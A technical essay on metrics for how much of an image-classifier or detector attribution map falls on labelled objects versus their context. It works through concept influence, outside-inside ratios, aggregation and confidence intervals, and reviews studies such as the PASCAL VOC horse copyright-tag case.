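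Concept influence, by Theiner and colleagues, uses only the k pixels with the highest attribution. It divides the share of these pixels that falls on a category by the share of the photograph that the category occupies:

$$ci_p = \frac{M_p / k}{N_p / N}$$

M_p is now the number of top-k pixels on category p, N_p is the number of pixels in the category, and N is the number in the whole photograph. A score of 1 means that the category has as many top pixels as its area alone would predict. Pfau and colleagues had already proposed the numerator, with a percentile in place of k, because rescaling a map doesn't change the order of its pixels. Theiner and colleagues set k to 1,000, about 2% of a 224 × 224 photograph, and skip any category that covers less than 5% of the photograph. The score can run from 0 to 20, since a category with 5% of the area and all of the top pixels gets 1/0.05.

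Theiner and colleagues interpret a concept influence of 1 or less as little or no influence, which seems too strict. Buildings that fill 60% of a photograph score only 0.9 even if they contain 54% of the top pixels. The top pixels also include evidence against the predicted place, because the study used a version of SmoothGrad that squares the attributions before averaging them.

### A worked example

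A hypothetical Tokyo photograph has 10,000 pixels. After thresholding, 2,000 of them remain in the attribution map, so its coverage is 20%. If each remaining pixel has an attribution of 1 and every other pixel has 0, we can compute all four scores from the pixel counts alone. The last column shows concept influence with k = 2,000.

| Category | Pixels | Kept | Share | R | Outside-inside ratio | Share ÷ area |
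|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 4,000 | 1,200 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 1.5 |
| Sky | 3,000 | 400 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 1.71 | 0.67 |
| Road | 2,500 | 200 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 3.00 | 0.4 |
| Sign | 500 | 200 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 2.0 |

Of the 2,000 pixels the map keeps, 200 are on the sign, so the sign's share is 0.10. The sign has 500 pixels in total, so its R is 200/500, or 0.40. Outside the sign, the map keeps 1,800 of 9,500 pixels, or 0.19, and dividing that fraction by the sign's R gives 0.47. The sign covers 5% of the photograph, so its share divided by its area is 0.10/0.05, or 2.0.

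The building ranks first by share and by the outside-inside ratio, while the sign ranks first by R and by share divided by area. The building's larger share is unsurprising because it is eight times as large as the sign. But the building still ranks first by the outside-inside ratio, which also corrects for size.

The reason is that concept influence compares a category with the whole photograph, while the outside-inside ratio compares it with the rest of the photograph. The building holds so many of the kept pixels that only 13% of the pixels elsewhere survive, well below the overall 20%. The sign holds so few that the rest of the photograph stays at 19%. With a for the category's share of the area, the relation is

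$$\mu = \frac{1-S}{1-a} \div \frac{S}{a}$$

The first fraction is usually close to 1 for a small category but can be much lower for a large one. For a small category, the ratio is therefore roughly one divided by the area-normalised score (1/2.0 = 0.5, compared with the actual 0.47). This makes the outside-inside ratio reasonable for testing whether the explanation depends more on buildings or on everything else, but poor for ranking categories that differ greatly in size.

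Thresholding also discards information about attribution strength. If the 200 kept sign pixels have an attribution of 4 each and all other kept pixels still have 1, the sign's share of the attribution rises to 800/2,600, or 0.31, and dividing by area gives 6.2. R stays at 0.40 and concept influence at 2.0 because both only count pixels. *READ* includes a measure that uses only the highest-valued pixel in each map and records how often it falls inside the annotated box. MambaLRP, a competing attribution method, did better on that measure, but the new method put a larger share of positive attribution inside the boxes.

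### Why R depends on coverage

If every kept count in the example doubles, to 2,400 for the building, 800 for the sky, 400 for the road and 400 for the sign, R doubles for every category, and the sign's R reaches 0.80. The shares don't change, because the total doubles too, so the share divided by area doesn't change either. The outside-inside ratio also stays the same, because both of its means double.

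The reason follows from rearranging the fractions. Let M be the number of kept pixels in the whole photograph and N the number of all its pixels:

$$\frac{S_p}{a_p} = \frac{M_p/M}{N_p/N} = \frac{M_p/N_p}{M/N} = \frac{R_p}{\text{coverage}}$$

Within one image, the area-normalised score is R divided by coverage. For the sign, it is 2.0 both before the doubling (0.40/0.20) and after it (0.80/0.40). R therefore combines how much the network's map favours a category with how much of the image the map covers.

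Comparing R between two networks can be misleading if their maps keep different fractions of each photograph. Suppose two classifiers distribute their attribution over the categories in the same proportions, but one has sharp maps that keep 20% of each photograph and the other has broad maps that keep 40%. R for signboards could be 0.40 in the first network and 0.80 in the second, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the second relies twice as much on signboards. A fixed threshold on rescaled maps can lead to this mistake because, after rescaling, a map with one sharp peak might have only 5% of its pixels above 0.5, while a map with a broad plateau has nearly half.

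In Tokyo photographs, Shi and colleagues found a higher R for VGG11 and ResNet18 than for two shallow networks in every category they plotted. They concluded that deep networks learn features that are easier to interpret as objects. The result could instead come from coverage, which is the sum of each category's R multiplied by its share of the area. If every R rises, coverage must rise too. Judging from a few example pictures, Shi and colleagues describe the ResNet18 maps as wider but the VGG11 maps as more selective. They report neither the threshold nor the coverage, so it is hard to separate the relative emphasis on signboards or buildings from the width of the maps.

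Dividing by coverage makes scores at different coverages more comparable, but not fully. R can't exceed 1, so the area-normalised score can't exceed 1 divided by coverage. The limit is 5 for a map that keeps 20% of the photograph and 2.5 for one that keeps 40%. In a map that keeps everything, each category scores exactly 1. The doubling in the example didn't change the score only because the new pixels had the same mix of categories as the old ones. Lowering the threshold of a real map adds regions with weaker attribution, so scores usually move toward 1.

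It is safer to keep the same number of pixels from every map, as concept influence does, but its coverage of 2%, or about 1,000 pixels, is narrow. When a network relies on a large area fairly evenly, small amounts of noise determine which pixels are in the top 1,000. In Grad-CAM, one cell of the 7 × 7 grid covers 1,024 pixels of the enlarged map, so the top 1,000 pixels are often a single blob around the highest peak, and the score mainly shows which object lies there. Computing the score at several coverages, such as 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%, would show whether the order of the categories depends on the coverage.

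*Ground Truth Evaluation* also defines relevance rank accuracy, a version that sets k to the number of pixels in the mask. With this k, the share of kept pixels equals R. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) still uses this version, along with a score that also checks the location of negative evidence. It works for comparing several attribution maps on one mask but not for comparing categories, because a random map would score about 0.05 on the sign and 0.40 on the building, and the coverage would differ in the same way.

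The width of a map can also be measured without any threshold. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) computes the entropy of attention maps, which resemble attribution maps, after scaling each one so that its values add up to 1:

$$H = -\sum_i p(i)\,\log_2 p(i)$$

Here p(i) is the scaled value of pixel i, and a lower H means a more concentrated map. H is 11.0 bits when the attribution is spread evenly over 2,000 pixels and 12.0 bits when it is spread evenly over 4,000, so doubling the number of pixels adds one bit. If two networks differ in average entropy, their R values may not be comparable.

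### Correcting for size

*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) measures how many of the most relevant pixels fall inside an object mask, and cautions that a larger mask is more likely to contain any given pixel. This does not bias comparisons that use the same mask. In one test picture, for example, 87% of the top pixels were inside the mask with one LRP variant and 35% with another, a gap that mask size cannot explain. However, mask size can explain differences in scores between categories. *Attention IoU* (2025), a study of face classifiers, therefore requires its score to be independent of size, since hair covers many more pixels than eyes do.

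The usual remedy is to divide by area, though the units sometimes differ. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* divides the attention on each object by its number of pixels and multiplies the result by 10,000. On a map of 224 × 224 pixels, evenly spread attention has a density of about 0.20, so a density of 0.40 corresponds to an area-normalised score of 2. The study then averages small, medium and large objects separately, with the groups divided at 1,024 and 9,216 pixels. This is sensible because dividing by area doesn't remove every effect of size.

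Small categories are still more sensitive to blur than large ones. If blur shifts 40 kept pixels from the sign in the worked example to the building behind it, the sign's score falls from 2.0 to 1.6 and the building's rises from 1.5 to 1.55, which cuts the sign's lead from 0.5 to 0.05.

Researchers exclude small categories, but their minimum sizes vary widely. Theiner and colleagues require a category to cover at least 5% of the photograph, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues require 1%, and Shi and colleagues drop categories that average fewer than 100 pixels per photograph, which is about 0.2% at 224 × 224. At that size, 5% is about 2,500 pixels, or a square of 50 × 50. A signboard score with the 5% limit therefore covers only photographs in which signboards are large or numerous. It excludes a street scene with one distant shop sign, even if the network relied on that sign to identify the city.

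Widening the masks is another option, because attribution often spills over an object's edge. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) sets negative attributions to zero, scales the rest to add up to 1, and sums them within a box around each object that includes a margin of one image patch. Theiner and colleagues repeated some of their measurements with masks widened by 3 pixels, and the median score of mountains rose by 0.44 in photographs that the network had located to within 25 km. The area in the denominator should be that of the widened mask, because using the original area would inflate the score.

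### Combining many photographs

A category profile needs one number per category for the whole collection, and there are several ways to compute that number. Suppose signs appear in three photographs, each with 10,000 pixels, and each photograph's map keeps 2,000 of those pixels.

| Photograph | Sign pixels | Kept sign pixels | Share ÷ area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street scene | 500 | 200 | 2.0 |
| Close-up of a sign | 4,000 | 400 | 0.5 |
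| Second street scene | 500 | 80 | 0.8 |

The mean of the three scores is 1.1 and the median is 0.8. When the pixels are pooled, 680 of 5,000 are kept, so R is 0.136, and dividing by the coverage of 0.20 gives a score of 0.68. The mean implies that signs get more attribution than expected for their area, while the median and the pooled score imply that they get less.

Pooling gives the close-up most of the weight, since it has 4,000 of the 5,000 sign pixels. *Towards Size-invariant Salient Object Detection* (2025) describes a similar problem in tests of networks that outline the most eye-catching objects in a picture, where measures that treat all pixels alike let large objects dominate. Pooled R has a second source of unequal weights. Let C be the coverage of photograph n and c the area-normalised score of the category in it. Because R within one photograph is C times c, the pooled value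 is

$$R_p = \frac{\sum_n N_{p,n}\, C_n\, c_{p,n}}{\sum_n N_{p,n}}$$

Maps that cover more of the photograph therefore raise R for the object categories in it. If fountains appear only in photographs with 10% coverage and cars only in photographs with 40%, and both get exactly the attribution that their area predicts, R is 0.1 for fountains and 0.4 for cars. Comparing R between categories can therefore be misleading even within one network.

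Computing a score for each photograph and then averaging the scores gives every photograph the same weight. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues average shares this way. *Aggregated Attributions for Explanatory Analysis of 3D Segmentation Models* (2024) uses a similar method for networks that outline organs in medical scans. It adds up the attributions in each region of a scan, with the option of separate totals for positive and negative values, and then averages over scans. A few extreme photographs can dominate the mean, especially after division by a small area.

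Theiner and colleagues chose the median to limit the effect of outliers. For signboards, the median and mean support different conclusions, although the paper remarks that the two generally support similar ones. In photographs that the network located to within 25 km, signboards have a median concept influence of 0.60 and a mean of 1.27. They get less attribution than their area predicts in the typical photograph, but must get much more in a minority. One would expect this pattern from a cue such as a readable place name, because most shop signs give little information about the location and a few identify it. Since the median hides that minority, publishing both numbers, along with the fraction of photographs above some fixed score, would describe such a category better than either number alone.

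Hinns and Martens instead rank the named segments within each picture by the absolute value of their mean attribution, then average the ranks across pictures. This makes maps with different scales comparable without rescaling, but a segment that consistently counts against the label can rank as high as one that consistently counts for it. Ranks also ignore the size of the differences between segments, so a segment that leads by a factor of ten gets the same rank as one that leads by 1%.

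### Missing and rare categories

Most categories are absent from many photographs, so a category's average attribution depends on whether those photographs are counted. Hinns and Martens distinguish relative aggregation, which averages only over the photographs that contain the category, from absolute aggregation, which averages over all photographs and counts the attribution as zero where the category is absent. Suppose signboards appear in a tenth of the photographs with a mean attribution of 3, and buildings appear in all of them with a mean of 1.2. Signboards score 3 with relative aggregation, which ranks them above buildings, but only 0.3 with absolute aggregation, which ranks them below. Buildings score 1.2 either way. The relative score measures how strongly the network responds to a signboard when there is one, while the absolute score measures how much signboards contribute to the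 network's behaviour on the whole collection.

For some scores, the formula determines how to treat a photograph that lacks the category. A missing category has a share of zero, so recording a zero makes sense. Its area-normalised score is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so the photograph has to be left out. Pooled R is the same either way, because an absent category adds nothing to either sum.

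Absolute aggregation can also make attribution methods appear to agree. Hinns and Martens compared six methods on pictures of Chihuahuas and got very similar rankings. They warn that this similarity can mislead, because an undetected segment automatically ranks last, and segments that the segmentation network detects more often rank higher whatever the attribution method does. Their diagrams therefore also show each segment's relative rank and the number of pictures in which it appears.

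Rare categories are more likely to get extreme scores, so researchers usually set a minimum number of photographs per category. This minimum can change which category ranks first. Theiner and colleagues require 50 photographs in their main results, where towers rank first with a median of 1.51 among photographs located to within 25 km. In their appendix, they lower the minimum to 10, and houses rank first with 1.98. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues require at least 150 images per concept, partly because they also need images to train their probes.

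### Confidence intervals

A confidence interval shows how uncertain each category's score is, whereas a cut-off at 50 photographs treats 49 as useless and 51 as sufficient. A simple way to get an interval is to resample the photographs (the bootstrap). With 1,000 Tokyo photographs, each repetition draws 1,000 at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and computes the category score. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. Each draw should take whole photographs, because neighbouring pixels on one signboard are very similar and resampling pixels would make the interval far too narrow.

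Suppose a category appears in only ten photographs, with a score of 12 in one and 0 in the others. The mean is 1.2, which suggests slightly more attribution than the area predicts. But a bootstrap resample misses the one high photograph 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and the 95% interval for the mean runs from 0 to 3.6, so the data don't show whether the category gets more or less attribution than its area predicts. Medians also need plenty of photographs. If 50 scores are sorted by size, a 95% interval for the median runs from about the 18th to the 33rd. With 10 scores it runs from the 2nd to the 9th, which leaves out only the lowest and highest scores.

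Many street photographs aren't independent because they were taken at the same spot. The Tokyo collection of Shi and colleagues has 12 photographs from each spot, taken in different directions, and the Pittsburgh collection has 24, taken in different directions and at two angles. If all 12 photographs of each Tokyo spot had the same signboard score, the true standard error would be √12, or about 3.5, times the one calculated for independent photographs. The different directions make the real factor smaller, but it is probably still above 1. Drawing whole spots instead of single photographs accounts for this dependence.

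With 150 object categories, about seven or eight of the 95% intervals will miss the true value by chance, and a reader looking for surprises in the profile is likely to notice those first. Hinns and Martens address this problem when they rank segments. They use 100 pictures per class and compare pairs of segments with Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which use the differences within each picture. They then apply the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. For Chihuahuas, the eyes ranked first, and the ears and the head did not differ significantly.

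To compare two networks on the same photographs, one should use the same resample for both and compute the difference between their scores each time. A photograph with an unusually prominent signboard then affects both scores, and much of its effect cancels in the difference. The resulting interval applies only to these two trained networks. Retraining them from different random starting weights could change the signboard scores by more than the interval covers, and resampling photographs would not reveal this.

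## How much of an explanation lies on the labelled object

When a label names an object, the shortest category profile has two entries, one for the object and one for everything else. Bach and colleagues measured such a profile in 2015 for the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, in the study that introduced the outside-inside relevance ratio. Participants in the competition had speculated about how much the classifiers relied on context, and the boxes around the labelled objects made it possible to check.

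### Two classifiers on PASCAL VOC

The study compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that isn't a neural network. A Fisher vector classifier represents many small patches of a photograph as lists of numbers and compares them with a vocabulary of typical patches. It averages the deviations from this vocabulary over the whole photograph, and a linear classifier turns the averages into a score for each class. Since the averages mix patches from the object and the background, one would expect the background to affect the scores. For the deep network, Bach and colleagues took CaffeNet, already trained to classify ImageNet pictures, and trained it further on PASCAL VOC.

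The Fisher vector classifier required an adapted version of LRP, which passes the class score back to the patches and spreads each patch's relevance evenly over its pixels. To check the maps, Bach and colleagues replaced patches with random ones, starting with the most relevant. The class score fell faster than when they replaced patches in random order.

The classifiers were graded by average precision. For the class "horse", one sorts all test pictures by their horse score, from highest to lowest. At each picture that contains a horse, one calculates the fraction of pictures up to and including that one that contain a horse. The average precision is the mean of these fractions. Averaged over all 20 classes, it was about 60% for the Fisher vector classifier and 72% for the deep network.

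The table lists the classes that Bach and colleagues single out for high or low context use, and the horse class. The two "high" entries for the deep network come from Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, a short summary by the same group. A dash means neither paper singles out the class.

| Class | Average precision, Fisher vector (%) | Average precision, deep network (%) | Context use, Fisher vector | Context use, deep network |
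|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 79.08 | 88.08 | high | low |
| Boat | 70.88 | 77.20 | high | – |
| Chair | 51.92 | 51.04 | high | high |
| Sofa | 49.31 | 49.48 | high | high |
| Dining table | 58.06 | 64.62 | high | – |
| Potted plant | 28.62 | 49.99 | high | – |
| Bicycle | 66.44 | 79.69 | low | – |
| Motorbike | 69.34 | 79.33 | low | – |
| Car | 80.96 | 86.30 | low | low |
| Sheep | 49.58 | 74.04 | low | low |
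| Bird | 45.90 | 80.77 | – | low |
| Cat | 59.92 | 81.10 | – | low |
| Dog | 42.28 | 76.17 | – | low |
| TV monitor | 54.33 | 67.08 | – | low |
| Horse | 80.45 | 81.60 | – | – |

The Fisher vector classifier generally had the higher ratio. The classes where it relied heavily on context make sense, because boats appear with water, aeroplanes with sky, and the other four in living rooms. Bicycles, cars and motorbikes all appear on streets, so a street does little to distinguish them.

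Bach and colleagues say the deep network did much better than the Fisher vector classifier on every class where the deep network used little context. This is true of birds and dogs, but the gain for cars was 5.3 percentage points, less than the 6.3 for boats, which they treat as a small difference. The deep network used a lot of context for chairs and sofas, the two classes where it gained least. It was 0.2 points better for sofas and 0.9 points worse for chairs. Perhaps it relies on the room when it can't recognise the furniture, but two classes are weak evidence for that.

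The ratio compares attribution per pixel, so it can be low even when most of the explanation lies outside the object. The average PASCAL VOC box covers 32% of the picture. If each pixel outside such a box gets half as much attribution as each pixel inside (a ratio of 0.5), the outside holds 0.68 × 0.5 = 0.34 units against 0.32 inside, slightly more than half of the total.

The sign of the relevance also affects the ratio. In one sheep picture, the Fisher vector map had positive relevance on the grass and negative relevance on a human face. Bach and colleagues describe their measure as one of positive relevance, but their printed formula doesn't remove negative values. If those values are kept, the relevance on the grass and the face partly cancels, and a classifier that uses both can get a low ratio.

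### Boats on water and horses with a copyright tag

For boats, the deep network's relevance lay mostly on the boat, while the Fisher vector classifier's lay on the water below it. Averaging the maps of many landscape-format boat pictures gave the same result, with the Fisher vector map brightest along the bottom and the deep network's map brightest in the middle. Bach and colleagues expect the Fisher vector classifier to do far worse on boats out of the water. Testing on the PASCAL VOC test pictures won't reveal this weakness if the boats in them are on water too.

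The study's best-known result concerns the horse class. The two classifiers performed almost equally well on it, at 80.45% and 81.60%. In the example picture, the deep network's relevance lay on the horse, while almost all of the Fisher vector classifier's relevance lay on a small copyright tag in the bottom-left corner. When Bach and colleagues removed the tag, the Fisher vector map changed completely and the deep network's map hardly changed. The average Fisher vector map for horses was also bright in that corner, so the pattern wasn't limited to this picture.

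*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) traces the tags to Flickr, the photo-sharing site from which the organisers had automatically collected the pictures. Horse pictures there very often carried a copyright mark, which neither the organisers nor the participants noticed for many years.

The classifier can't have recognised horses by the tag alone, though people sometimes retell the story that way. Only about a fifth of the horse pictures in the training data had a tag. If the test pictures had it about as often, a classifier using only the tag could rank that fifth at the top of the list but would order the rest at random, and its average precision would be nearer 30% than 80%. A 2019 follow-up, *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, grouped the heat maps of the horse pictures with a semi-automatic method and found four strategies, including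 one that relied on a horse together with its rider, one on the tag in upright pictures, and one on wooden hurdles.

The outside-inside ratio adds together riders, hurdles and tags, since all of them can lie outside the horse's box. Horse is not among the classes that Bach and colleagues single out for a high ratio, and they found the tag by looking at the maps. A separate mask for each kind of context would at least have distinguished hurdles from riders.

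### Does depth explain the difference?

Bach and colleagues concluded that the Fisher vector classifier makes up for its lack of depth by using context, while deep networks base their decisions on the object and ignore its context. The claim about deep networks is too strong even for their own network, given its results for chairs and sofas. Kohlbrenner and colleagues later found that, for small objects in CaffeNet, at most 31% of the positive relevance fell inside the bounding box, which also counts against the claim.

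As for the first half, depth was one of several differences between the two classifiers, and the study can't separate them:

- **Training pictures.** The Fisher vector classifier learned from the 2007 edition of PASCAL VOC and the deep network from the 2012 edition. If the tags were less common among the later horse pictures, the deep network had less reason to learn them.
- **Pre-training.** Only the deep network had seen ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes include more than a hundred breeds of dog. Four of its five largest gains in average precision were for birds, dogs, sheep and cats. A network that starts with good detectors for animals has less need of grass or copyright tags, however many layers it has.
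- **Resolution.** The Fisher vector classifier worked on high-resolution pictures, and the deep network on small versions. Bach and colleagues themselves say that wool is harder to detect at the lower resolution. The same should hold for the small print of a copyright tag.
- **Cropping.** The deep network learned from five crops of each picture, one at each corner and one in the centre, and from their mirror images. A tag in the bottom-left corner can fall outside some of these crops, and mirroring moves it to the right and reverses its letters.
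- **Attribution method.** The Fisher vector maps spread relevance evenly over whole patches, so some of it spills from the object onto the background and raises the ratio.

Bach and colleagues give some credit to the network's training on many classes, which they think favours features of natural objects over things like copyright text. That is close to the pre-training explanation, which seems at least as plausible as the one based on depth.

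Comparing two deep networks avoids most of these problems. GoogleNet has 22 layers and CaffeNet has 8, and both were trained on ImageNet. Samek and colleagues found that GoogleNet's maps were sparser in many animal pictures and concentrated more on the face. But *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015), by largely the same researchers, reports that the two networks' maps were very similar. Both findings are based on looking at example pictures. The networks also differ in their first layer, where CaffeNet moves its filters four pixels at a time and GoogleNet moves them two, which changes the grain of the maps. An animal's face and body usually lie in the same box, so a shift from body to face would hardly affect the ratio.

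These networks all date from the early 2010s, and their ratios shouldn't be applied to current vision models. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, the 2026 study already mentioned, covers newer work, and the finding in its title doesn't fit a simple rule that bigger networks have more object-centred explanations. To test the effect of depth properly, one would train shallow and deep networks on the same pictures at the same resolution, without pre-training, and compute the maps with the same method.

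### When the output is a segment

A classifier outputs one score per class for the whole image, but a segmentation network outputs one per class for every pixel, so anyone computing an attribution map for a segmentation network must first choose which of these scores to explain. In *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping*, Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers (2020) adapted Grad-CAM by summing the class scores over any chosen set of output pixels, such as one car, and taking the gradients of that sum.

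This adaptation is flawed as a measure of context because it can highlight places too far away to affect the chosen pixels. The gradients come from those pixels, but they only determine the weights of the feature maps, and each feature map is active wherever its pattern occurs in the picture. The choice of layer also matters, because maps from layers closer to the output increasingly resemble the segment itself. Such maps place nearly all their highlighting on the object and contain little information about context.

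Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019), in *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, avoided this by taking the object out of the competition. Grid saliency leaves the object in the picture, paints everything else in one colour, and then looks for the smallest part of the context that must come back for the network to be as confident about the object as before:

$$M^* = \arg\min_M \; \lambda \sum_i M_i + \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j \in T} \max\big(f_j(x) - f_j(x_M),\, 0\big)$$

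T is the set of pixels in the object, f_j is the class score at pixel j, and x is the original photograph. M is a map with values between 0 (painted over) and 1 (restored), and x_M is the photograph with only the object and the restored context visible. The first sum penalises restoring context, and the second penalises any loss of confidence inside the object. If the object alone preserves that confidence, M can be zero everywhere. A larger λ gives smaller maps.

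Because the method selects the smallest sufficient context, it can miss redundant cues. If either the bicycle or the road alone is enough to identify a rider, the method restores only one and assigns no importance to the other, even if the network normally uses both.

#### A test with planted context

Hoyer and colleagues tested the method on synthetic pictures for which they knew the right answer. Each 64 × 64 pixel picture showed a handwritten digit on a background with one texture in the upper half and another in the lower half. The network had to find the digit's pixels and name the digit. In the strongly biased version, a certain texture appeared if and only if the picture showed a certain digit, say a 2. In the weakly biased version, the texture always appeared with the 2 but also appeared with other digits. The team made both versions for each of the 50 pairs of five textures and ten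 digits.

They first checked that the networks had learned the planted cue. Networks trained on biased data did worse on the biased digit when the test backgrounds were random, and the drop was larger for the strong bias. Performance also dropped on some similar-looking digits. For instance, a bias planted on 9 made the network worse at 4.

The main measurement was the share of the context map that fell on the half with the planted texture. A map unaffected by the texture would score about 0.5. Grid saliency scored above 0.9 for both the weak and the strong bias, while plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients scored around 0.5. Integrated Gradients put a lot of attribution on the context of both biased and unbiased digits, so a user would have trouble telling them apart.

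This is good evidence for grid saliency, because the researchers planted the cue and confirmed that the networks used it. It is weaker evidence against Integrated Gradients, because the version tested leaves out the factor (x_p − b_p) and takes absolute values, and either choice can change a category score considerably. The planted cue was very simple, a texture covering half of the picture, and the maps had only 4 × 4 cells. Street scenes have many smaller cues that overlap and can substitute for one another.

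#### Context in street scenes

Hoyer and colleagues then applied grid saliency to 500 photographs from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes with a category for every pixel. They added up the context map by category to get a context profile for each kind of object, and computed the same profile for a plain band around each object. Compared with the band, the context attribution for riders was much higher on bicycles and lower on road, vegetation and buildings. For bicycles, the attribution lay more on the pavement than on the road.

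They also compared correct answers with mistakes. The table gives some of the shares of context attribution.

| True category | Network's answer | Bicycle | Building | Vegetation | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rider | rider | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Rider | person | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Person | person | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Person | rider | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
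| Pole | pole | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Pole | building | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Pole | vegetation | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.03 |

When the network mistook a person for a rider, 18% of the context attribution fell on bicycles, compared with 3% when it was right. This difference doesn't show that the bicycles caused the mistake. The shares aren't corrected for area, and people whom the network mistakes for riders probably stand near bicycles more often than other people do, so even a map of random numbers would show some of the difference. Likewise, a pole that the network mistakes for a building probably stands in front of one.

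Comparisons within one photograph are more convincing, because the surroundings stay the same. In one example, the network labelled a pedestrian's head, shoulders and arms as "rider" and the rest of the body as "person". The context map for the "rider" part was bright on the handles of the stroller the pedestrian was pushing, but the map for the "person" part was not. Hoyer and colleagues suspect that the pose of the arms and the resemblance between stroller handles and bicycle handles led to the "rider" label.

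### Context scores for single concepts

An object's context can hold several cues, and a single map per object merges them. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, separated the cues inside the network. They treat each filter in a layer as one concept, such as the spotted texture of giraffe skin, and run LRP backward through that filter alone. This gives one attribution map per concept. The context score of a concept is the share of its positive attribution that lies outside the object, averaged over n pictures:

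$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\sum_{i \notin T_j} A^+_{i,j}}{\sum_{\text{all } i} A^+_{i,j}}$$

Here T_j is the box or mask of the object in picture j. A score of 0 means the concept lies entirely on the object, and 1 means it lies entirely on the context. The score does not correct for the object's area, so an evenly spread map would score 0.9 for a frisbee that fills 10% of the picture and 0.4 for a bus that fills 60%. Comparisons between concepts of the same class are therefore safer than comparisons between classes.

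Dreyer and colleagues computed these scores for two segmentation networks and two object detectors, which draw a box around each object they detect and name it. They found that the same concept can belong to the object in one class and to the context in another. One filter responded to a wavy texture in bird feathers, which are part of the object, but also in blankets on beds and in the water around boats, which is context.

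The scores were checked by changing the backgrounds with noise or flat colours and recording how much each concept's relevance changed. A concept with a high context score should be sensitive to these changes. The table gives the correlation and root-mean-square difference between the context scores and the changes in relevance for YOLOv6, one of the detectors.

| Source of the context score | Correlation (%) | Typical difference, YOLOv6 (percentage points) |
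|---|---|---|
| Concept maps traced back to the pixels | 69.4 | 16.7 |
| LRP relevance inside the network | 66.8 | 16.9 |
| Filter activity | 65.1 | 41.4 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 43.0 | 25.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 24.7 | 23.1 |

A correlation of 0.69 means the context score accounts for about half of the variation in sensitivity (0.69² ≈ 0.48). The score and sensitivity typically differ by 17 points, so a concept with a score of 0.5 could easily have a sensitivity of 0.35 or 0.65. Filter activity correlates almost as well, but it greatly overstates context because a giraffe filter responds to every giraffe in the picture, not only the one in the box. The check is also not fully independent of LRP, because it measures changes in the relevance that LRP computes rather than changes in the detector's output.

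Dreyer and colleagues examined the detector's output in a few cases and noticed that frisbee detections relied on filters for dog concepts. Setting those filters to zero lowered the frisbee score by about 6% in pictures with a dog and hardly changed it in pictures without one. When they painted the dog out of one picture, the detector missed the frisbee.

A network's dependence on context can reflect how often objects appear together in its training data. For example, 97% of surfboards in the training data appeared with a person, but only 5% of people appeared with a surfboard. Switching off the person concepts reduced the surfboard score more than switching off the surfboard concepts reduced the person score. This difference would be expected if the network learns whichever context is reliable.

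### Average maps for each category from D-RISE

LRP and Grad-CAM need access to the inside of the network. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) presents D-RISE, which needs only the network's inputs and outputs. D-RISE covers random parts of the photograph, runs the detector, and measures how similar the best matching detection is to the original one. It repeats this for about 5,000 random masks and adds up the masks, each weighted by its similarity score. Parts of the photograph that are usually visible when the similarity is high get high values.

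The similarity has to cover both the object's position and its class, so D-RISE multiplies the overlap of the two boxes (their shared area divided by their combined area) by the similarity of their class probabilities. If a mask leaves an overlap of 0.8 and a class similarity of 0.9, it gets a weight of 0.72. Some detectors also estimate how likely a box is to contain any object, and D-RISE uses that estimate as a third factor.

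Petsiuk and colleagues averaged these maps for each category of COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with boxes and masks. They first cut out every detection with some of its surroundings and scaled the cut-outs to a common size. For people, the upper body was brightest. For giraffes, the attribution was spread over the whole animal, and the average showed two overlapping giraffes, one facing left and the other right. For sinks, an area above the box was bright. They only later realised that this was the tap, which the people who drew the boxes hadn't counted as part of the sink.

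Aligning the maps by their bounding boxes removes some of the blur from pixel-by-pixel averaging, but only for context with a fixed position relative to the object, such as a tap, which is nearly always above the sink. A dog can be on any side of a frisbee, so its attribution would spread faintly around the frisbee and be unrecognisable as a dog. Using object masks would still count that attribution under "dog".

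As with grid saliency, the researchers tested D-RISE by adding an artificial cue to the training pictures. They put a coloured dot on a top corner of the box around every fire hydrant and stop sign, then trained the detector YOLOv3 on these pictures. On normal test pictures, the detector's average precision was 11% lower than usual for hydrants and 13% lower for stop signs, but did not drop for other categories. The average map for hydrants had a conspicuous bright spot in the top-left corner. When the researchers moved the dot elsewhere in a picture, the detector sometimes reported a hydrant where there was none, and the map for that false detection highlighted the dot.

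A dot centred on the corner of a box lies partly inside the box and partly outside it, so an outside-inside ratio would split the dot's attribution between object and context. The average map keeps the dot's position, so the dot is easy to see.

### Why attribution on context is not in itself an error

In the maps of Bach and colleagues, rails were evidence for "train" and tableware was evidence for "dining table". They comment that the context can be "the informative part". Plates and cutlery make up much of the difference between a dining table and a desk, so a classifier that ignored them would be worse.

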